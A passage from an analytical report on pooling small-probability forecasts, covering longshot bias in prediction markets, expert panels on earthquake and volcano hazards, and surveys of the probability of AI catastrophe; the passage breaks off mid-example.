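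The confidence interval for the pooled return is very wide for a study of 588 million trades, because all the shares in a contract pay out or fail together and related contracts depend on the same event. Most of the uncertainty comes from the cheapest shares. Leaving out purchases at 2 cents or less changes the pooled return to −23.8% and narrows the interval to between −34.7% and −12.8%, which excludes zero.

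The result for shares below 5 cents is also mixed. They lost 17.9% with the money pooled and 0.5% with contracts weighted equally, but gained 8.0% with events weighted equally. The evidence for overpricing is therefore weaker as prices approach the probabilities that matter for catastrophes.

Expensive shares give a more consistent result. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned between 0.3% and 0.8% under all three methods, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero.

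### Who loses on cheap shares

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided accounts into five equal groups by how long and how much they had traded, and found that all five lost money on cheap shares. The least experienced group lost 38% and the most experienced lost 22%. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy cheap shares lost 22.0% on such purchases in the following month, hardly more than the 20.3% that everyone else lost.

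Heavier trading didn't remove the bias either. Cheap shares lost 28.7% in the quarter of cases with the most previous trading, compared with between 4% and 7% in the other three quarters. On Kalshi, the bias was largest in the 20% of contracts with the lowest trading volume, but Bürgi and colleagues found that it didn't shrink steadily as volume rose further. A lack of traders alone therefore doesn't explain why long-shot contracts are overpriced.

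As on Kalshi, Polymarket buyers did worse when they accepted an offer than when they posted one. With contracts weighted equally, buyers of cheap shares lost 31.2% when they accepted an offer and 3.5% when they posted one. With the money pooled, the gap was smaller, with losses of 22.2% and 17.6%.

### Differences between subjects

The bias also depends on the subject of the bet. The next table shows the returns on Polymarket shares priced below 10 cents in five subjects.

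| Subject | Contracts weighted equally | Money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Cryptocurrency | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

Only politics and cryptocurrency show clear losses under both methods. The sports figures are too uncertain to establish a reversed bias, since the interval for the pooled return runs from −75% to +111%. But sports has more contracts than any other subject, and if people overestimated small probabilities in the same way across all subjects, the bias should appear there too.

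Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured differences between subjects on both exchanges with a method that fits this report's terms closely. For each subject and time to settlement, Le fitted the equation

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price.

If a is near zero, b is the factor by which one would have to extremize prices away from 50% to match the outcomes. A b above 1 indicates a favorite-longshot bias.

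On Kalshi, b was 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month before settlement. Sports prices were nearly right up to a week before settlement, but b was 1.74 more than a month before. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hour, with a b of 0.69, but b was 1.37 more than a month ahead. Political prices on Polymarket also needed to be more extreme, by a factor of 1.45 on average.

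These factors resemble those that improved forecasts on Metaculus, but Le left out all trades below 5 cents and above 95. The factors therefore come entirely from the middle of the scale, and applying them to tiny probabilities means extrapolating. With the factor of 1.73 that Le found for political contracts more than a month ahead, and ignoring a, a price of 5 cents would mean a probability of 0.61%.

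The Polymarket returns suggest that extending these factors to lower prices would overcorrect. A factor of 1.45 implies that political shares priced at 5 cents pay out 1.4% of the time, a loss of 72%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses of 46% and 16% on political shares below 10 cents. Both are well short of 72%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and weight trades differently.

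Even on one exchange, results differ on which subjects have the most distorted prices. Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker relationship between price and profit in politics than in most other subjects on Kalshi, while Le found the largest distortion in politics. Weighting may again be part of the reason, because Bürgi and colleagues counted each recorded price once and Le gave large trades more influence. Large political trades had a b of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for political trades of a single contract. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in b between subjects, horizons and trade sizes is estimation error.

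### Distant events

A contract on AI catastrophe could run for decades, so the effect of time on its price matters more here than the effect of its subject. Page and Clemen tested their theory about the cost of waiting on 1,787 contracts from Intrade, an early online exchange. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time overall and 10.9% in politics. The bias was stronger in prices from more than 100 days before settlement.

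The bias was also stable enough to exploit. Page and Clemen tested a trading rule on the later half of the markets, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every one priced below. The rule earned 9.55%, though a trader who could earn 25% a year elsewhere would have gained nothing by using it. Intrade already paid interest on balances over $20,000, but this evidently was not enough to remove the bias.

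Near zero, however, Intrade prices looked about right. This is surprising because in Page and Clemen's model, the cost of waiting stops all trade in distant contracts at such prices. They suggest that the remaining traders may have been betting for enjoyment or trying to influence the price. They also note that a curve of real frequencies must approach the price as both near zero. Prices could therefore look accurate on a graph because the gap is small in percentage points, even if the relative error is large.

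Other records mostly show that prices are worse further from settlement. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket contracts, found that the bias grew with time to settlement and appeared in every subject, including sports. Its overall b was 1.11, so a price of 5 cents would correspond to a probability of 3.6%.

But the effect of time to settlement on cheap contracts again depends on the weighting. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, the pooled loss grew from 11% on shares due to settle within a day to 15% within a week and 30% within a month. With contracts weighted equally, the return rose from −13% within a day to +2% within a month.

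### Records with no bias or a reversed one

Several markets have priced unlikely events well. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Berg and Rietz that found no favorite-longshot bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa. Christiansen (2007) ran small markets in the summer of 2006 and found them well calibrated, including for small probabilities, although participants had no incentive to trade.

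In some sports the bias is reversed, and bets on the less likely winner cost too little. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this in baseball and hockey betting and in some American bets on the margin of victory.

Cheap contracts can even go from overpriced to underpriced within a single market. Qiu and Qiu followed Polymarket contracts on the highest temperature of the day in ten cities. Forty-eight hours before the daily peak, contracts below 10 cents cost about 0.9 points too much, but between nine and three hours before it they were slightly too cheap. The error was larger for contracts between 75 and 95 cents, which cost about 10 points too much six hours before the peak. When Qiu and Qiu simulated betting against the cheap contracts 30 to 48 hours ahead, 97.8% of the bets won, but the few losses outweighed the many small gains, and the bets lost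 0.13% of the money even before fees.

### From losses to probabilities

A return converts directly into a frequency when all the shares cost the same:

frequency = price × (1 + return).

A loss of 6.3% on 5-cent contracts therefore means they pay out 4.7% of the time. The next table makes the same conversion for the main records. Where a study averaged over contracts at different prices, the table uses 5 cents as a representative price, so those rows are approximate.

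| Record | Price | Return | Frequency of payout | Price divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, contracts weighted equally | 5 cents | −6.3% | 4.7% | 1.07 |
| Polymarket, money pooled | 1.17 cents | −19.3% | 0.94% | 1.24 |
| Intrade, politics | 20 cents | −45.5% | 10.9% | 1.8 |
| Kalshi, 10 cents or less | 5 cents | −60% | 2.0% | 2.5 |
| US racetracks, 100 to 1 | 0.99 cents | −61% | 0.39% | 2.6 |

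Even the largest of these distortions is small compared with the effect of the choice of pool, which changed the five forecasters' result by a factor of up to 160. A loss of 60% corresponds to paying only two and a half times the fair price.

Across contracts with different prices, the average return can be negative even though the prices are too low on average. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and pays out 0.5% of the time, and another costs 9 cents and pays out 10% of the time. Their returns are −50% and +11%, which average −19%. But the first price is half a percentage point too high and the second is a full point too low, so on average the prices are a quarter of a point too low. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found this pattern when they weighted contracts equally. Buyers of cheap shares lost 6.3%, although the shares paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied.

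The conversion also can't be extended to a probability of 0.1%. Kalshi allows no price below 1 cent. Polymarket does, but the narrowest price bands in the study by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe are a cent wide, so an event at 0.1% falls in the same band as one at 0.9%. The result at 5 cents fits overpricing by a constant proportion and overpricing by a constant 0.3 points equally well. A 0.1% event would trade at about 0.107 cents under the first rule and at 0.4 cents, four times its probability, under the second.

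The contracts also cover much shorter periods than AI forecasts do. The most common Kalshi contract in Bürgi and colleagues' sample was open for 24 hours, and none of their prices came from more than ten days before closing. The longest Intrade contract lasted 649 days. If the bias grows with the time to closing, any contracts traded on events at the end of the century could be mispriced by much more than these.

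All of these records also concern familiar kinds of events, such as elections, games, temperatures and the price of bitcoin, where there are enough outcomes to compare with prices. That comparison isn't possible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

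## Expert panels on earthquakes, volcanoes and reactors

Engineers who design nuclear plants have long needed probabilities for events nobody has seen at the site, such as an earthquake strong enough to damage the reactor. Their method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, estimates how likely the ground is to shake harder than a given level in any year. Geologists disagree about many of the inputs, so analysts question a panel of experts and pool their answers. The resulting probabilities are often below 1 in 10,000 a year, and regulators, power companies and outside scientists have argued about them in public for decades.

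### Two studies of the same nuclear plants

In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered 56 of them for a group of power companies. The two studies' mean probabilities differed greatly at most sites, but their medians were much closer. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a committee set up to improve the method concluded that such differences come mainly from procedure, not geology.

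Livermore questioned 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes happen, and 5 on ground motion, which is how hard an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance. A computer program paired every earthquake expert with every ground-motion expert, for 55 pairs, and drew random values from the ranges they had given. For each plant, it produced a distribution of yearly probabilities, with a mean and percentiles, so no expert had to state the final probability.

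The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1989) identified ground-motion modeling as the main source of uncertainty. Modest differences between ground-motion models produce large differences in probability. In Livermore's later figures for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, the chance of shaking above 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) is 6.4 times the chance of shaking above 0.5 g, and 67 times the chance of shaking above 1 g. A model that predicts twice as much shaking from the same earthquakes would therefore raise the probability of exceeding 0.5 g by a factor of 6.4, and one that predicts four times as much would raise the probability of exceeding 1 g by a factor of 67.

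One ground-motion expert, identified only as Expert 5, raised Livermore's results so much that the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) gives them with and without that expert's model. According to the department, Livermore's median for a typical plant at 0.2 g was 1.67 times EPRI's with Expert 5's model and 1.06 times EPRI's without it.

The Department of Energy also compared the 85th percentile with the median, which allows a rough estimate of the mean. If the natural logarithms of the values are normally distributed, their standard deviation σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median, divided by 1.036. The mean of the values is then e^(σ²/2) times the median, as in the earlier example of noisy answers.

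| Study | 85th percentile divided by median | Estimated mean divided by median | Median compared with EPRI's | Estimated mean compared with EPRI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Livermore without Expert 5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Livermore with Expert 5 | 11.2 | 15 | 1.67 | 12 |

By this estimate, Expert 5 roughly quadrupled Livermore's mean. Without Expert 5's model, the medians nearly match, but the means still differ by a factor of three because Livermore's distribution is wider than EPRI's.

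### Questioning the experts again

Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. Sobel (1994), in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, traces much of the excess width to a questionnaire. Geologists describe how often earthquakes happen with the equation

log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m. The questionnaire had asked for a, for b, and for the uncertainty in each.

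Suppose an expert finds two combinations plausible, a = 3 with b = 0.9 and a = 3.4 with b = 1.0. Both imply one earthquake of magnitude 4 every four years, which matches the records, and their rates at magnitude 7 differ only twofold. But a program that draws a and b separately will sometimes pair 3.4 with 0.9 and sometimes 3 with 1.0. Neither pair fits the records, and their rates at magnitude 7 differ almost thirteenfold, a much wider range than the expert believed. Bates's random mixing of answers about AI had a similar flaw, although there it lowered the mean.

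In the second round, Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them the curves that their earlier answers implied, and asked how often they expected earthquakes of two magnitudes. Their uncertainty shrank greatly, but their preferred values hardly changed. The ground-motion experts reviewed recent research, then estimated the shaking for particular magnitudes and distances. The Department of Energy reports that Expert 5 also changed the disputed model.

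The mean probability of exceeding 0.2 g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the plant. The new earthquake rates alone lowered it about fivefold, and the new ground-motion estimates lowered it by a factor of 1 to 10. Since the experts' preferred earthquake rates had barely changed, most of that fivefold drop came from asking them better questions. Noise had inflated the old mean, and Livermore removed much of that noise without changing its pooling method.

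### The committee's guidance

The Department of Energy, EPRI and the regulator sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, whose seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations. For the hardest questions, the committee wanted a facilitator to lead a panel of experts through several rounds of discussion. The experts should first act as evaluators, weighing all the credible models instead of promoting their own. Each would then estimate what the whole community of informed experts would believe if everyone had seen the same evidence. This makes agreement easier to reach, because experts who disagree about the geology can still agree on how widely opinions range.

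Budnitz and colleagues accept equal weights only if the experts are equally credible, depend on one another's data to the same extent, and together represent the wider community. Earlier studies often used equal weights chosen in advance. A single indefensibly high probability could then swamp the others and produce a result that even the expert who gave that probability didn't consider typical of the field.

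In one example, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale could occur throughout a large region. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view a weight of one-fifth. If the expert admits that only one seismologist in a hundred would agree, the facilitator might instead give the view a weight of 1 in 100. If the outlier estimates the probability at 1 in 1,000 and everyone else estimates it at 1 in 100,000, this change lowers the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

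Budnitz and colleagues see little point in reducing the weight of an expert whose probability is unusually low, because such an answer hardly affects the mean. Facilitators would therefore intervene mainly against high outliers, and each intervention would lower the mean. This removes inflation if the high answers are mistakes. To try to ensure that they are, the committee defines an outlier as an expert whose answer is far from the rest and who can't support it with solid data or reasoning. But the facilitator and the other panelists judge whether the reasoning is solid, so an expert with sound but unfamiliar evidence could also be given less weight. An accurate summary of a community's opinion also includes any error that most of its members share.

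### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in a region with several young volcanoes. A panel of ten experts estimated the yearly probability that a dike, a sheet of rising magma, would cut through the repository. Coppersmith, a member of the 1997 committee, describes the panel as one of the first uses of the committee's method.

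The experts worked from counts of past eruptions, as the Civilian Radioactive Waste Management System's *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, explains. In the simplest version, an expert divides the number of eruptions in a region by the length of the record and the area of the region, then multiplies by the area of the target. The target is larger than the repository, because a dike can reach it from an eruption nearby. With invented numbers, five eruptions in a million years across 1,000 square kilometers and a target of 3 square kilometers give

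(5/1,000,000) × (3/1,000) = 0.000000015,

or 15 in a billion a year.

The ten experts' mean estimates, in chances per billion per year, were 1.6, 4.3, 5.8, 9.9, 11, 14, 18, 18, 30 and 33. The panel's official result is the mean of these, 15. Their median is 12.5 and their geometric mean of odds is 10.7, so the highest of the three pooled estimates is only 1.4 times the lowest. In the earlier example, the five forecasters' mean was ten times their geometric mean of odds, even though their probabilities were thousands of times larger than the volcano experts'. Small probabilities therefore don't by themselves make the choice of pooling method important. The choice mattered more in the earlier example because the forecasters' answers ranged over a factor of 2,000, compared with about 20 for the volcano experts.

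The pooled distribution had a 90% range from 0.54 to 49 in a billion. Disagreement between experts accounted for about a third of its variance, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The largest part of that uncertainty came from estimating an eruption rate from so few eruptions. When each person in a survey gives only a single number, researchers can't separate disagreement between people from each person's own uncertainty.

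The analysts also tested whether another panel would have given a different answer. They recalculated the result for every possible subset of the ten experts and for 1,000 simulated panels drawn at random from the ten, with repeats allowed. The mean changed little for subsets of more than five experts, and the analysts concluded that repeating the whole process probably wouldn't change the result significantly. But because both tests reuse the same ten people, they can't detect an error that all ten share or show the effect of evidence that none of them has seen.

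*The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* puts the original panel's mean slightly higher, at 17 in a billion, and describes how a later magnetic survey, in 1999, raised the possibility of more buried volcanoes nearby. In *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, Perry, Cogbill and colleagues discuss the effort to update the assessment ten years on. Other researchers proposed a frequency as high as 1 in a million a year, about 20 times the top of the panel's 90% range. Critics replied that a frequency above 200 in a billion was hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody had found any old dikes in the repository's footprint.

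### The mean or a percentile

Pooling experts' estimates gives engineers a distribution, but they need a single number for a design. Livermore's revised figures for the Robinson plant in South Carolina show how much it matters which number they choose.

| Shaking above | Mean yearly probability | Median | 85th percentile | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 1 in 370 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 230 | 3.4 |
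| 0.25 g | 1 in 4,400 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 g | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 14 |
| 1 g | 1 in 96,000 | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 160,000 | 35 |

The mean and the median move apart as the shaking becomes rarer. At 0.5 g and above, the mean is higher than the 85th percentile, so it depends heavily on the top 15% of the distribution.

Engineers who preferred the median objected to relying on that part, which the experts found hardest to estimate. The Department of Energy called the median the most stable estimate. For its own sites, it recommended the medians of both studies, leaving out Expert 5, and used a correction factor of 1.65 or 1.80 to approximate a mean. Some engineers also objected to high estimates because small safety margins added at every step multiply, which can make the final requirement two or three times as strict as anyone intended.

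The argument for the mean is that a decision about safety should depend on expected harm. Oconee, another plant in South Carolina, has almost the same median as Robinson at 0.25 g, about 1 in 32,000, but its mean is 1 in 14,000, while Robinson's is 1 in 4,400. A rule based on the median would treat the plants alike, even though the experts' models imply that strong shaking is about three times as likely at Robinson. Adding the mean probabilities for several plants also gives the expected number where shaking will exceed 0.25 g in a year, which adding medians does not.

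A high percentile, such as the 85th, isn't always a safer choice than the mean. At the Robinson nuclear plant, it is slightly higher than the mean for moderate shaking (0.25 g) but 40% lower for the most dangerous shaking (1 g).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used both medians and means. It once required designers of new plants to plan for an earthquake with a median yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, a figure based on 29 existing plants. By 2004, preliminary results had raised the figure for those plants to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models, according to the commission's *Issue 199*. Using the median had limited the influence of one extreme expert, but the figure still moved when the whole field's views changed. The commission later used mean curves from Livermore, EPRI and the US Geological Survey to estimate how often earthquakes would damage reactor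 cores.

The mean is the better estimate of the probability if the high estimates come from models that may be right, for the reasons that Ord and others give, but it is too high if they come from a badly designed questionnaire. Livermore's second round suggests fixing the questionnaire first and then taking the mean, because a median hides both the mistakes and the legitimate worries.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

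The 1997 committee relied on reputation and discussion to judge credibility. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures it with test questions. Before giving their views on the real question, experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each one, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

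Cooke compares the observed shares s₁ to s₄ with these expected shares, p₁ to p₄, by calculating

2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where n is the number of questions. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions. An expert with one true value below the range, one above it and nine in each middle part scores 1. An expert with four below, four above and six in each middle part scores only 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and the product sets the expert's weight in an average of probabilities. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Narrow ranges help, but they rarely make up for poor calibration.

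Cooke and colleagues have collected results from dozens of panels in a database. Most of the experts in it are overconfident, with true values falling outside their 90% ranges much more than 10% of the time. This error is far more serious for rare events. Suppose 20% of true values exceed an expert's 95th percentiles, when only 5% should. If the expert's distributions are normal and centered correctly but too narrow, an outcome the expert gives a 0.1% chance really has a 5.7% chance. Overconfidence about a quantity therefore lowers each expert's probability of an extreme outcome, which is the opposite of how noise affects the mean of many people's tiny probabilities.

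Performance weights have usually beaten equal weights on the test questions, but this overstates their advantage because the same questions set the weights. The advantage shrinks when researchers use some questions to set the weights and others to score them, and researchers disagree about how much remains. Experts also answer the test questions with 5th and 95th percentiles, so the answers provide little evidence of whether an expert can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

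### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

When experts give whole probability distributions, analysts can average them in two ways. They can fix a level of shaking and average the experts' probabilities of exceeding it, or fix a probability and average the corresponding levels, called quantiles.

Suppose two experts estimate the strongest shaking that a site will experience over a long period. One expects 0.2 g and the other 0.3 g, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.05 g. Their probabilities of shaking above 0.4 g are 0.003% and 2.3%, with a mean of 1.1%. Averaging their quantiles instead gives a normal distribution centered on 0.25 g with the same standard deviation, which puts the probability at 0.13%, about an eighth of that mean.

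The results differ because averaging probabilities includes the experts' disagreement in the final uncertainty, while averaging quantiles leaves it out. Including it raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.05 g to 0.07 g. The extra width helps if the experts are as overconfident as those in Cooke's database. If they are well calibrated and have different evidence, it makes the pooled distribution too wide, for the reason Ranjan and Gneiting proved.

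Researchers can choose between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities only when they ask forecasters for a quantity, because a yes-or-no question about AI catastrophe has no quantiles. Karger and colleagues propose asking for one such quantity, the number of deaths that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded. Averaging forecasters' answers could give a much lower risk of extreme losses than converting each answer into a distribution and averaging the probabilities.

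### Applying these methods to AI catastrophe

Livermore's corrections to its questionnaire would work for AI too. Researchers could show respondents what their answers imply, such as the total probability from six separate stages, and let them revise. They could ask for a range as well as a single number, and for an estimate of informed opinion separate from the respondent's own view. They could also report the mean alongside several percentiles, so readers can see when a few answers account for most of the result.

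Performance weighting is harder to apply to AI. Many short-range questions, such as future benchmark scores, could be used to test forecasters, but accuracy on such questions had almost no relation to long-range views in the XPT. Weights based on that accuracy would probably have changed the pooled probability very little.

The biggest obstacle to using these methods for AI is that earthquake and volcano experts don't have to judge a tiny probability directly. They estimate quantities such as eruption rates, areas and shaking at a given distance, and then multiply them. Small earthquakes also provide evidence about large ones, because both follow the same equation. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe similar extrapolations for asteroids, pandemics and solar flares. They also cite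 an attempt to apply the approach to AI failures, which didn't produce a probability. A chatbot's mistakes may not be small versions of a loss of human control. AI systems also change from year to year, while the Yucca Mountain panel could study millions of years of volcanic activity.

Estimates can differ widely even when experts have a model and some data. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk that research on modified flu viruses causes a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but their results differ by a factor of more than 10 million. The historical record can also mislead, because nobody would be alive to record a disaster that had killed everyone. For AI catastrophe, experts have no agreed equation or long record to rule out the most extreme estimates, so the pooled probability depends much more on how researchers question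 people and combine their answers.

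## Surveys of the probability of AI catastrophe

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from surveys that ask people for the figure directly. Their headline results range from below 1% to above 30%. Part of that range comes from how the answers were pooled, and the rest from who answered and what they were asked.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the last two rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June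 10, 2026.

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes an MIT panel of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

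| Survey | People | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| XPT, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Same | 2100 | 3% | – |
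| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | Same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |
| MIT Delphi panel, 2025 | 272 AI experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | – | 21.5% |

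### AI researchers

In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied. It asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random. The general version asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The third limited the general question to the next 100 years, and the median was 5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean for this 100-year version.

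Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so the control version should not have the higher probability. But people tend to answer in round numbers, which makes the median move in jumps. On the general version, 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, and on the control version 51% did. That difference was enough to double the median, and in samples of this size it could be due to chance.

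Every respondent also divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three rounds, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* about the surveys lists the results as still to come, so the 2023 answers are the newest available from this series. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general version of the question ranged from 0% to 70%.

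The 53% of respondents who answered below 10% contributed at most 5.3 points to the mean of 16.2%, so at least two-thirds of it comes from the other 47%. Trimming therefore has less effect here than in the earlier noise example, where 6% of respondents produced nearly half of the mean. Dropping the highest 5% of answers would lower the mean to between 11.8% and 13.4%, still more than twice the median.

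At least 5% of respondents answered 0%, so the geometric mean of odds would be zero even after winsorizing at the 5th percentile. If exactly 5% answered 0% and the analyst replaced those answers with a small floor value, lowering the floor from 0.1% to 0.0001% would reduce the pooled odds by 29%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the XPT from June to October 2022, making forecasts in four stages and refining them in teams. Some of the published medians are based on 88 superforecasters. Participants had to write out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

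The tournament asked about two kinds of AI disaster: catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people remain. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
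| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100. The experts' median is also imprecise because there were only 29 AI experts. For 2100, Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. These intervals show only how much the medians might change with other people from the same groups, not how far the medians might be from the right probability.

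Giving more weight to the best reciprocal scorers would lower the results further. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top fifth of the AI experts (only five people) and 0.088% among the top fifth of the superforecasters. But superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The scores may therefore reflect familiarity with the group as well as good judgment.

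### The effect of one high answer

The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the highest answer on the published graph was 10%. If 79 people answer one in a million and one person answers 10%, the mean is about 1 in 800, which is 1,250 times the median. The 10% answer raises the geometric mean of odds by only 16%.

The actual answers were even more spread out, because the institute had cut off the top of the graph. The highest answer in the first stage was 21.9%, and the reported standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points. For answers between zero and a maximum M, the variance can't exceed

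mean × (M − mean).

If no answer was above 21.9%, a standard deviation of 2.6 points requires a mean of at least 0.3%, about 3,000 times the median.

An answer of 10% for a date eight years away may well be a slip or a misreading. But an analyst has to be very sure of that to keep the pooled probability near one in a million. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that this forecaster is right would contribute 0.01% to the pooled probability, a hundred times the median.

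### Recomputing the tournament's result for 2100

The tournament's individual answers are public. All groups together gave 163 estimates of the probability of extinction caused by AI between 2023 and 2100. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. The nonzero estimates ranged from about one in 100 billion to 92%, and the middle 90% of them ran from about one in a million to 37%. The pooled estimates below leave out the zeros.

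| Pool | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Between 3.5% and 8.9% |
| Median | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.43% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% by √3 | 0.008% |

The mean is known only to within a range because the available summary converts every answer to a yearly risk before averaging. The average yearly risk is 0.12%, which compounds to 8.9% over 78 years. This is an upper limit because compounding an average yearly risk overstates the average 78-year risk. The lower limit comes from the highest answer, 92%, which is 29 times its yearly equivalent of 3.19%. The ratio is larger for every other answer, so the mean is at least 29 times 0.12%, or 3.5%.

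Even the lower limit for the mean is more than 400 times the extremized result. The treatment of zeros has a smaller effect. Counting the seven zeros as one in a million lowers the geometric mean of odds from 0.43% to 0.30%, and counting them as one in a billion lowers it to 0.22%.

The answers are skewed toward low values in log odds. The 5th percentile is 9.3 below the median, while the 95th is only 4.1 above it. This long tail of very low answers pulls the geometric mean of odds below the median. Symmetric errors around one shared view would not produce this skew.

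### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth wave, respondents estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

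| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of progress. LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower figure even when assuming rapid progress. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026.

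LEAP's medians can't be combined by weighting each one by the chance of its scenario and adding them up. Suppose there are only two scenarios and three respondents. The two cases below contain the same answers, except for which respondent gives which chance of rapid progress.

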